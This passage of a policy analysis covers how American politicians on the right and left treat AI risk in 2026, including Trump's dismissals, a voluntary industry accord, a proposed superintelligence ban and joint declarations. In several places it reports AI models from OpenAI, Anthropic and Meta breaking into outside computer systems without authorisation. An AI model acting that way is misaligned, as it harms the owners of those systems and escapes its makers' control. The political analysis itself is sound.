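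It is unclear how many pastors and churches share this view, since two evangelical leaders cannot speak for a movement of many denominations. CBN News, a Christian outlet, gave a full account of Jacob Coxon's warnings in September 2026, including his comparison of superintelligence to an alien species with a mind that people don't understand, but covering the warnings is not the same as endorsing them.

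National-security conservatives worry about hackers, terrorists and foreign governments. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a one-page briefing on an executive order that Trump signed in June, warns, citing the World Economic Forum, that new models can find unknown software flaws on their own, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with very little human help. John Thune's Senate bill on catastrophic risks is meant to cover the use of AI to develop biological weapons. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, is more concerned with who gets the hardware. His Chip Security Act of May 2025 would require export-controlled advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location, to make them harder to smuggle to China.

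Some Republicans in Congress think AI risk is urgent. Anna Paulina Luna has called for a special session, which would put AI ahead of Congress's ordinary business. The Los Angeles Times counts her and Sanders among the "strange bedfellows" working on legislation against AI's greatest dangers. Thune is moving more slowly, negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and with Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who in 2025 led a Senate attempt to stop states from regulating AI for several years.

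Republican governors have mostly argued about whether states or the federal government should regulate AI. In November 2025 Ron DeSantis of Florida opposed federal preemption, which would block state AI laws, and called it a subsidy to Big Tech. The following month he proposed an AI bill of rights for Florida, with protections for children who use chatbots. Spencer Cox of Utah, who signed one of the first state AI laws in March 2024, has also argued that states must be able to protect children and families. Both governors disagree with the White House, which sought a single national framework in a December 2025 executive order. Their positions are weak evidence of concern about catastrophe, since a governor can support state authority and child protection without having any opinion on superintelligence.

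### Trump, Johnson and Sacks

In three Truth Social posts on 14 September, Trump wrote that AI would not take over the world or destroy humanity, and that the only guardrail it needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He said the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies, and he described criticism of AI and data centers as a conspiracy that pleased only China. *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026) quotes another of the posts, in which Trump claimed that people attack AI only because the United States leads in it, and added, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!"

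Trump gave no technical reason for thinking an AI takeover impossible. He said that fear of one would benefit China, but that doesn't make the warnings false. He also boasted that his administration had already stopped AI executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, from doing bad or potentially bad things, so he evidently thinks the industry needs some control.

Trump was milder in remarks that CBN News reported that week. "We can put up guardrails," he said, though he thought critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". He therefore rejects both a slowdown and the possibility of catastrophe, but has not ruled out regulation.

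Speaker Mike Johnson accepts that AI could run out of control, but he objects mainly to acting hastily. According to The Straits Times, he wanted lawmakers to meet the leading AI executives first, and said he had raised the idea with Trump. He also thought the companies should "self-police".

Part of Johnson's case is that Congress could easily choose the wrong guardrails if it legislated within days, while the executives still disagree about them. But he has given no date for ending the discussions, and the Los Angeles Times doubted whether he would let any of the House bills reach a vote. If Congress waits for rival companies to agree, it may not act for a long time.

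David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI "czar" and now co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, distrusts people who warn about AI risk. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" after one of its executives warned about AI, Transformer reported. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had also recently dismissed "existential risk".

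When Amodei and Sam Altman called for a slower pace in September 2026, Sacks replied on X that a company frightened by its own unreleased models can slow down without anyone's permission, and that he would support that decision. He argued that companies that want antitrust law suspended are trying to form a cartel, and that those that want a regulator to approve their models are trying to replace product liability law, which lets people sue a company for harm its products cause. He also thought their motives were not purely altruistic, because a very damaging cyberattack would expose them to huge claims.

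Suspicion of a company that asks for regulation is reasonable, since established businesses can often bear the cost of new rules more easily than smaller rivals. But Sacks's account of the companies' motives assumes that some of the danger is real, because fear of lawsuits is a reason for caution only if a damaging attack could happen. Product liability also has limits, since courts award damages after the harm and a company cannot pay more than it owns. Hindustan Times takes the companies' side on antitrust, noting that they would probably need a waiver to coordinate a pause without fear of prosecution.

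Others in the government share his suspicion. In September the Defense Department posted a graphic promising "Americanism, not effective altruism". Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others. Many early funders of AI-risk work came from the movement, and Sacks has criticised them too.

### The China argument

The race with China is the main reason that Trump and Johnson give for resisting a slowdown. Neither has laid the argument out in full, but their statements imply five premises:

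1. The United States and China are racing to build the most powerful AI, and the United States is ahead.
2. The winner will gain a decisive advantage. In Trump's words, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"
3. A pause or hasty regulation would hold American companies back enough for China to overtake them.
4. China would not slow down in return.
5. A Chinese victory would be worse for Americans than the dangers of building AI quickly.

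If all five are true, the United States should neither pause nor regulate in haste. The argument does not rule out carefully designed rules that cause little delay, so Johnson can make it and still ask for guardrails.

Few conservatives dispute the first premise, but the argument is strongest if the United States has only a narrow lead. Trump says that it leads "by a lot". If he is right, the country could accept any delay shorter than its lead and still be ahead.

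The second premise relies on an idea common in the industry. The Los Angeles Times reports a belief among researchers that the first company to master recursive self-improvement will advance so fast that nobody else can catch up. The same process could also put AI beyond human control, and then no country would win. The superintelligence statement that Bannon, Beck and Moore signed treats this possibility as serious. Trump's argument holds only if AI is both powerful enough to settle a contest between great powers and certain to obey whoever builds it. Both conditions could be true, but calling an AI takeover a hoax does not establish either of them.

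Conservatives disagree most over the third premise. Hawley and Thune want testing, which takes far less time than an open-ended pause. Trump withdrew a draft order on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hinder American companies competing with Chinese models, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), a law firm's analysis. The draft reportedly asked companies to share their most advanced models with the government up to 90 days before release. Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit, evidently because he thought a month of voluntary review would not make American companies lose the race with China.

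Vance and Sacks also weaken the third premise, because both say that companies worried about their models should stop or slow down on their own. If a leading American company halted, China would gain just as much ground whether the company chose to stop or the government ordered it to. A conservative who accepts a voluntary halt must therefore have another reason to oppose a compulsory one, such as distrust of regulators or of cartels.

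Security hawks answer the fourth premise by looking for ways to slow China down without its consent. Cotton's chip bill is one example. Another is the bill Hawley introduced in January 2025 to ban trade in AI technology and joint AI research with China. If such controls worked, American companies could spend more time on safety without losing their lead. But the controls would have to work for years against a government determined to evade them.

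Some evidence suggests that Beijing also worries about AI. On 14 September China's spy chief warned that AI could endanger the Communist Party's control of the country. The foreign ministry, responding to the American debate, complained of "fearmongering" and "vicious competition". Neither statement shows that China would agree to slow down, though a threat to the party's control would be a reason to consider it. Amodei told CBS News that competition with China was "the toughest dilemma", and that without it the industry could take much more time.

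The fifth premise compares two dangers, and a little algebra shows what it requires. Suppose that racing ahead lowers the probability of a Chinese victory by *q* and raises the probability of an AI catastrophe by *r*. Let *V* be the harm from a Chinese victory and *K* the harm from the catastrophe. Racing is the safer choice only if

*q* × *V* > *r* × *K*

Trump in effect assumes that racing China adds nothing to the risk of an AI catastrophe, so any benefit is enough to justify it. Those who think that AI could kill everyone consider that outcome far worse than a Chinese victory, because the dead would include all Americans and all Chinese. If it were 20 times as bad, racing would be justified only if it lowered the chance of a Chinese victory by more than 20 percentage points for every point it added to the chance of catastrophe. Nobody has measured how much racing would change either probability.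 The China argument cannot show that the risk of catastrophe is small, because it has to assume this.

### What the administration has done

Trump repealed many of Joe Biden's guardrails for AI within hours of returning to the White House in January 2025 (O'Brien, 2026). Arnold & Porter describe the administration's approach over the following year as deregulatory and "innovation first", and regard the executive order of 2 June 2026 as a notable departure from it.

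The order created a way for the government to examine the most capable models before their public release. It gave a group of agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), 60 days to design secret tests of what models can do. The NSA makes the final decision on which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. The order also sets up a clearinghouse in which the government and the industry find and repair software flaws, and it tells the Justice Department to prioritize crimes committed with AI-aided hacking.

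Companies do not have to take part in the review. The text states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing or permitting system, but it does not specify what happens to a company that declines. Arnold & Porter point out that agencies could use this omission to create incentives for joining.

Conservative critics had already influenced the order. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) cites reports that Trump postponed the May signing after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders. The main change in the signed version was a shorter review, and it kept classified government testing. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the order but complained that the administration was redoing work it had "hastily dismantled".

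The 60 days ended on 1 August, and early that month the government introduced its voluntary security review. The review's terms were still unclear in mid-September, and The Straits Times reported that industry observers doubted it would have much force under an administration that prefers light regulation.

On 29 September, two weeks after the "hoax" posts, Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed an accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

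- It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people intend, during training and after release.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An external auditor or evaluator makes an independent assessment.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not a law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into laws or regulations over time. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord "a start", whereas Sacks took it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

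The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days. The new name invites confusion because Bannon and Moore use "superintelligence" to mean a future system that outperforms people, which they think nobody should build yet, while Trump uses the phrase for all AI, including what people already use. On 6 November, RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) quoted a post in which he promised to work with states that wanted to become rich "by having them", apparently meaning data centers. The post is therefore little evidence of whether he wants machines that surpass human beings.

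On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members. Trump told the group to keep America ahead in the technology. He also said it would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This outreach may give the evangelicals who had written to him a way to be heard.

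The Force had formally adopted its charter by 15 October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It then told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). If the 120 days began when the charter was adopted, they will end in mid-February 2027.

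The administration kept to this course after the midterms. On 5 November, two days after the vote, the Justice Department announced its own task force to protect American AI from foreign states, international criminal organisations and fraudsters. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the newly elected Democratic majorities will investigate what technology companies did over the previous two years, which gives the companies a reason to keep some distance from Trump.

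On 3 December officials met the six companies again and agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will implement its controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

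### Do the acts concede the risk?

The administration's acts concede some of the danger that Trump denies, but they stop short of the catastrophe he called a hoax.

The June order and the Justice Department's task force are meant mainly to stop hackers, criminals and foreign governments from using AI against Americans. These measures do not contradict Trump's posts, because a president can take the threat of misuse seriously and still think it absurd that AI would destroy humanity.

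The accord is harder to reconcile with them. Its signatories promise to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The threat in that sentence comes from the model itself, not from a criminal using it. OpenAI's agents had done this kind of thing at Hugging Face in July. By signing, Trump accepted that an AI system can act against its makers' wishes, which is a limited form of loss of control. His officials went further when they asked companies to report such behaviour and set dates for controls against it.

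None of these documents commits Trump to the view that AI could escape for good or kill everyone, and he may reasonably doubt that one break-in leads to the end of humanity. But he now has to explain why small failures of control are common enough to need auditors while large ones are impossible, and calling them "things that won't happen" doesn't explain much.

Trump's acts are weaker evidence of how much the danger matters to him, because they oblige companies to do almost nothing. Business Standard notes that AI developers were already running their own safety tests and publishing the results. Outside auditors and board committees would add something if they were truly independent. Trump may also have had political reasons for signing the accord. He signed it five weeks before an election, when most voters wanted the government to do more about AI, and a voluntary accord let him show that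 he was acting without giving up his opposition to binding rules. How the administration responds if a company misses the 31 December deadline will be better evidence of how seriously it takes the risk.

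## How do leaders on the left speak about AI risk?

The best-known Democratic leaders believe in the danger that Trump calls a hoax, and they want binding rules where he has relied on voluntary ones. Politicians on the left disagree about how much AI development to stop. Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligence permanently, while others would let companies keep developing their models under outside supervision. The disagreement matters more now because the midterms gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress from January 2027.

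### Sanders and Casar

On 3 September 2026, five days before Jacob Coxon resigned, Sanders and Greg Casar called for a ban on superintelligence. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the organised left wing of the House Democrats. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders's office cited break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and a Meta model that hacked another company after a testing mistake gave it internet access.

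Sanders and Casar presented their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Their press release, which the Orlando Advocate carried as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes two kinds of AI that nobody could develop or deploy. The first exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains. The second is able to destroy or disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing the federal government", even if it isn't smarter than people at everything. An earlier summary quoted by MeriTalk used a looser definition that covered AI able to match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which might have included models already on sale.

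Companies would also have to pause work on other advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set up safety rules and a review process. After that, they would need federal approval to deploy such systems. The government could dissolve a company that broke the law (the sponsors call this the "corporate death penalty"), and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

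In an interview earlier in 2026, Casar said that Democrats were "in the wilderness" on AI and should become "AI populists" who stand with working people. He expected the technology to turn "a few billionaires into trillionaires" while leaving millions of Americans poorer, as Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*. By September he was also warning of deaths from AI, and complained that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". He told reporters that his and Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

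Sanders links the risk of extinction to his distrust of the billionaires who own AI companies. In a Senate speech on 2 December, he said that AI smarter than people could escape human control. He cited Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI and who puts the chance of human extinction within a few decades at 10 to 20 percent. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders admitted he was no expert. But he argued that critics who call him an alarmist are asking the public to rely on "the decency, the honesty" of those billionaires. Sanders quotes executives such as Dario Amodei and Elon Musk as evidence that AI is hard to control, but he doesn't want them in charge of managing the danger.

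Sanders compared AI to a restaurant that a health department would close for making its customers sick. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that his speech followed Amodei's announcement that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models for fear that people could lose control of them.

The restaurant comparison is imperfect, because health inspectors can point to customers who got sick, while Sanders wants to act before the disaster he fears most. New medicines are a closer match, since their makers must show they are safe before selling them. Sanders also conceded that the fears might prove misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry", as Giella (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. That reasoning works only if the downsides of a pause are small compared with the risk it removes,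 and Sanders has said more about the risk than about the downsides.

Sanders also exaggerated his mandate when he told the Senate that 46 of 47 local votes to restrict data centers had sent "an unmistakable message", since those votes were not about superintelligence. Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only a president can declare a national emergency, so Sanders's declaration has no legal force. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January.

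Sanders answers the China argument by proposing a treaty. In an Associated Press interview that appeared in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), he said that Ronald Reagan was an "arch-conservative" but still negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, a communist. An AI treaty would be harder to enforce, because inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can check what software a rival is training. The bill also calls for export controls, so it does not depend entirely on Chinese cooperation.

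The Los Angeles Times reported that some people inside the industry support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence might turn out wonderfully or disastrously, and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, expects the present course to end in an existential catastrophe. In Congress, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wrote the day after the midterms that a pause and a ban should top the party's agenda on its first day in power, and Casar replied, "Yes!"

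### The party's leaders

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay was published, Hakeem Jeffries said on television that lawmakers should act "so that we can slow down, as the CEOs have recently acknowledged", according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). Like Sanders, he cited the executives' warnings, but he did not say that their wealth and power were part of the problem.

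Jeffries did not name a bill. When the host asked in the same interview whether he expected to become Speaker, Jeffries said Democrats wanted to win the House to lower the cost of living, make health care affordable and fight corruption. He did not include AI, although he had just promised that it would be a high priority at a meeting of House Democrats that week. NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) found that Democrats appeared ready to wait because they expected to win at least one chamber in November. Waiting made political sense for a minority that could pass nothing alone, but it was an odd response to a danger Jeffries had called urgent.

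Chuck Schumer has been calling for quick action on AI for more than three years. In June 2023, when he led the Senate majority, he called AI a "moment of revolution" and said the government must move fast to regulate its developers, according to the Associated Press's *AI is a 'moment of revolution,' top Democrat says*. He then led "Insight Forums" on AI policy, but by September 2026 Congress had done little to restrain the industry.

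Schumer said on 14 September 2026 that "warning bells are ringing louder than they ever have" and that Congress must act if Trump did not. He demanded a classified briefing on the testing of frontier models, Chinese access to advanced chips, and AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure, The Straits Times reported. Republicans who worry about national security raise the same subjects. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that, at an event in Washington two days after the midterms, Schumer said one of his priorities for 2027 would be protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centers. Electricity bills are a much more ordinary problem than catastrophic risks, though he may still care about those too.

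Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton spoke about AI in the week of Coxon's resignation. The Los Angeles Times wrote that they had urged Democrats to treat AI as an acute national-security crisis, which describes Clinton's remarks better than Obama's.

Obama said at a fundraiser on 10 September that AI was "moving very fast in private hands" and could become dangerous. He advised Democrats to campaign on a plan for safety, a plan to protect children, and a concrete account of which jobs AI might displace, according to the Associated Press's *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). He also praised AI's potential to speed up drug development. Mint's *Barack Obama urges Democrats to develop a clear public AI safety plan* adds that he had met Amodei and Sam Altman.

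Clinton was more alarmed. On 11 September she said that AI was becoming "too dangerous" for party conflict to paralyse Washington, and that the leaders of AI companies were in effect asking the government to stop them. She wanted a commission that would work as fast as Operation Warp Speed, which sped up the development of a COVID-19 vaccine during Trump's first term. She called the programme "the one good thing" he did in that term. She also wanted the government to enlist China's help during Xi Jinping's visit later that month.

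Greg Sargent, a columnist at The New Republic, argues in *The Real Reason Obama's Harsh Warning to Dems About AI* (2026) that most Democrats have roughly the right position on AI, but that their arguments are too narrow to convey what is at stake. He urges them to make a more ambitious case.

Democrats also had an electoral reason to speak up. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* cites an NBC News exit poll in which 65 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Both figures are far above the one percent reported by the pollster Brent Buchanan, probably because a voter can call many issues major but name only one as decisive. The question also combined AI with data centers, so the answers don't show how many voters had advanced AI in mind.

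### Legislators with narrower plans

Many Democrats who write AI bills would regulate development without stopping it. Richard Blumenthal's bill with Josh Hawley relies mainly on mandatory government testing. Ted Lieu, who sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, says people must be able to turn off systems that go rogue. If they can't, he told CNN, they might as well move to a South Pacific island and "wait for the apocalypse".

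Lori Trahan wants independent experts to test leading models against safety standards, and she also wants to change who pays when AI causes harm. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers without being told to, the hospital might struggle to prove that anyone at the developer was at fault. According to The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would let victims sue the developer when its system does something that would be illegal for a person, such as breaking into computers. David Sacks also relies on liability law, but he presents it as a reason not to require a regulator's approval.

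Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has published a framework of six principles that includes enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release, and mandatory incident reporting. Abdul El-Sayed, the newly elected senator from Michigan, wants an independent agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration. James Talarico, newly elected in Texas, wants tighter export controls on advanced chips and training for workers AI might displace.

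The National Law Review finds Democrats divided over licensing, federal charters, liability and taxation. These tools deal with different dangers. A licence or a charter, which would put AI companies under bank-like supervision, lets the government intervene before anyone is harmed. Liability makes companies pay for harm afterwards, which gives them a reason to be careful. Taxes can share AI profits with people who lose their jobs, but do little to prevent loss of control of AI.

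Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, promised "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation". The worry about innovation is that approval takes time and money, which could delay useful products and hurt small companies more than large ones. Drug development, Obama's example, is one area where delay could do harm. Supporters of testing can reply that their rules would apply only to the most advanced models, which few companies can afford to build, and that several of those companies' leaders want to go slower. This is a weaker defence of Sanders's pause, which could last a long time. Lofgren has also sought oversight. In October she and other senior House Democrats asked five AI companies to report cases in which their systems acted in ways their designers had not intended.

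### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some progressives and scholars of AI ethics think that politicians who talk about extinction are helping AI companies. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, make this argument on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that studies how AI affects people's rights. They accept that AI carries long-term risks but object to putting those risks above everything else.

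One of their complaints is about arithmetic. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions, and its supporters often multiply the probability of an outcome by the number of people it would affect. Suppose that a policy lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and that a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives:

0.01 × 1,000,000,000,000 = 10,000,000,000

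The policy would save 10 billion lives on average, more than the number of people alive today. No hospital or anti-discrimination law could match that number, even if the one percent were a guess. Loi and his co-authors say such percentages usually are guesses, because they come from experts' opinions about something that has never happened.

They also object to treating superintelligence as inevitable, because it leads people to ask how to make it safe rather than whether citizens want it at all. Finally, they say that fear of a distant catastrophe benefits AI companies. It does not threaten current profits, and a company that pays for safety research can look responsible while avoiding blame for discrimination or the environmental damage its data centers cause.

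According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2025 that the AI safety debate often puts abstract future scenarios ahead of harms that fall hardest on marginalised communities. The article also quotes a former Biden official who said that people on the left in Washington think effective altruists "are the devil".

These objections are stronger against longtermist philosophers than against Sanders and Casar. Sanders talks about people who are alive now, and a 10 percent chance of extinction would be intolerable even if nobody counted future generations. But he relies on Hinton's estimate, which is the kind of expert guess that AlgorithmWatch distrusts. On inevitability, Sanders and Casar agree with AlgorithmWatch, since a ban makes sense only if people can choose not to build something.

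Events have also weakened the claim that warnings cost the companies nothing. Technology shares fell sharply on 5 November 2026, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development and partly because they doubted that the industry's huge spending would pay off. Altman had already postponed OpenAI's initial public offering until 2027, citing safety. Since the break-ins in July, some forms of loss of control also count as present harms.

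The critics are still right that legislators have limited time, and a ban on superintelligence would not help a job applicant rejected by a biased program. Sanders has tried to work on both kinds of problem. In June he introduced a bill that would impose a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and put the proceeds in a public wealth fund. However, he cannot ensure that Congress will debate both of his bills.

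### From everyday worries to larger ones

Campaigners who want to join the two causes argue that everyday worries can lead voters to the larger ones. Alex McCoy, who organises left-wing allies for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that people feel the effects of AI on jobs, children and surveillance now, and that this "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. McCoy regards the everyday problems as symptoms of a deeper one, which is that a group of unaccountable billionaires is gathering great power. He thinks people who fear extinction have seen the same problem from another side.

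John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but thinks campaigners must "take side roads" to reach the subject. The article gives the hypothetical example of an Ohio family in which the father worries about his office job, a data center is going up behind the local school, and a teenager spends hours with ChatGPT. Sherman wants to start with such worries and then explain the larger danger. Talking about extinction alone had not drawn crowds. A march in San Francisco in March 2026 to stop the AI race attracted at most a couple of hundred people. A 2025 Seismic survey, cited by Transformer, found that existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group.

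Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks this strategy could backfire. He argues that if a movement takes up every complaint about AI, legislators may satisfy it with child-safety laws or limits on data centers, without addressing the risk of extinction. He would rather rely on expert credibility and on the broad but vague public support for regulation. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate anyway, and that organized voters will decide what the laws contain.

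Leicht and McCoy could each cite events from the weeks after the midterms. Schumer's promise on energy costs is the kind of substitution Leicht fears. But Ansari and Casar put a superintelligence ban first, and by 4 December Democrats were turning to AI's worst dangers, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Politicians may be taking McCoy's path, but that doesn't prove that voters are too.

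### Left and right compared

The table compares two groups on the left with two on the right.

| | Who is to blame | What they fear most | Remedy | Trust in government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | Billionaire owners of AI companies | Extinction, along with lost jobs and concentrated wealth | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Would create a powerful new department, but distrust Trump |
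| Schumer and Jeffries | Trump and Republicans, for failing to act | AI that develops faster than safeguards | Action by Congress, with few details | Rely on a Congress led by Democrats |
| Hawley and Bannon | A small technology elite | Power over workers, families and the country | Compulsory tests (Hawley) or a ban (Bannon) | Would use federal power against the companies |
| Trump and Sacks | Critics who exaggerate, and companies with selfish motives | Losing to China (Trump) or a cartel of AI companies (Sacks) | Voluntary controls and existing law | Trump trusts his own authority; Sacks distrusts new regulators |

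On AI, Sanders and Steve Bannon agree with each other more than either does with some leaders on his own side. Both call AI companies' owners "oligarchs", and both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, though separately, according to NEPM. The Business Times' *Why Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon are agreeing on AI* calls their alliance the clearest sign that the debate no longer follows party lines. The alliance shows that people on the left and the right can reach the same remedy. But neither man leads a party, and the party leaders disagree about whether Congress should slow the industry at all.

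The two sides use different language even when they want similar things. Sanders and Casar borrow examples from consumer protection, such as dangerous toys, restaurants and food trucks, which makes regulation sound like routine government work. Hawley writes about the working man and the child's bedroom, JD Vance about Frankenstein, and evangelical leaders about whether it is wise to make machines greater than people. They emphasise family, faith and human dignity. When Sanders praises Reagan, or Clinton praises Warp Speed, they choose examples that might also persuade Republicans.

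Leaders on the left and right disagree more about China than about the AI companies. Clinton and Sanders see China as a possible partner in restraint, while Trump and Mike Johnson see it mainly as a rival that would benefit from American restraint. There is some overlap, since the export controls Talarico supports resemble the measures that Republican security hawks want.

Relying on the government to regulate AI is awkward for both sides. Sanders thinks Trump has "very little understanding" of AI, but if Congress created a Department of Artificial Intelligence before January 2029, Trump would nominate its first secretary. A hostile secretary could approve dangerous models or enforce the ban weakly. The National Law Review notes that Democrats' proposals generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed. This provides one safeguard, since California could keep its own protections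 even if Trump's appointees did little.

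## What have the two sides signed, proposed and voted for together?

Republicans and Democrats have together signed declarations on advanced AI and sponsored several bills to regulate it, but none of those bills had become law by early December 2026. The broadest coalitions formed behind nonbinding demands. Politicians found it harder to agree on who could stop a dangerous model and whether states could keep their own rules.

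### Joint declarations

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls only for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". The signatories Transformer lists include Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck and Johnnie Moore on the right, as well as Susan Rice, who served in the Obama and Biden administrations, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under presidents of both parties. The demand is strict, but it doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition or decide that scientists had reached a consensus, so people who would disagree about an actual law could all sign it.

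In March 2026 the institute brought a wider group together behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration. More than 40 organisations back it, according to *Some of America's biggest ideological enemies just signed the same AI declaration*, the gaming site Attack of the Fanboy's summary of NBC News reporting. The Progressive Democrats of America, the Congress of Christian Leaders and a union, the American Federation of Teachers, helped to draft it. The process ended with a meeting in New Orleans to ratify the text. The declaration's five topics include keeping humans in charge and making AI companies accountable. It opposes AI monopolies and calls for prosperity that everyone shares, democratic control over major transitions, and controllable AI tools that strengthen families and protect individual liberty. The signatories include Bannon, Beck, Rice, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the economist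 Daron Acemoglu.

Joe Allen, a senior fellow at Humans First, called the declaration "the product of painstaking consensus" among people who ranged from "reasonable techno-optimists" to "quasi-Luddites". Groups that negotiate a text over several meetings have probably thought harder about it than celebrities who sign a one-sentence statement. But a longer list of demands also gives people more reasons to sign. A teachers' union could sign to protect jobs and a church network to protect families, even if neither fears extinction.

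The same institute organised both declarations, and Bannon, Beck, Rice and the businessman Richard Branson signed both, so the two are not independent evidence of agreement. The best-known signatories on the right are broadcasters and religious leaders, who cannot vote in Congress.

The Pro-Human Assembly of 15 September 2026, where Bannon and Bernie Sanders both called for laws to slow AI down, attracted more attention. Sanders had also arranged a closed briefing that week for lawmakers of both parties. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, among the planned speakers. *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) reported afterwards that Tegmark wants an "FDA for AI". The Food and Drug Administration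 decides whether new medicines may go on sale, so the comparison implies government approval for AI models. Attending a briefing shows that senators are willing to hear that idea, but it doesn't amount to endorsing it.

In May 2026, Dean Ball, who advised Trump's White House on AI, and Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden's, wrote *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I* together. The article appears on the website of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Ball and Buchanan argue that AI poses immediate risks to national security and that its development could overwhelm a slow and distracted government. They think both parties could agree on clear steps, but that "Washington lacks urgency".

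Like Bannon and Sanders, Ball and Buchanan fear inaction, but they start from what they describe as a contest with authoritarian powers for control of AI's future. They want a government able to manage the technology, while Bannon and Sanders want the technology to slow down. Both pairs cross party lines, and a politician could support one and oppose the other.

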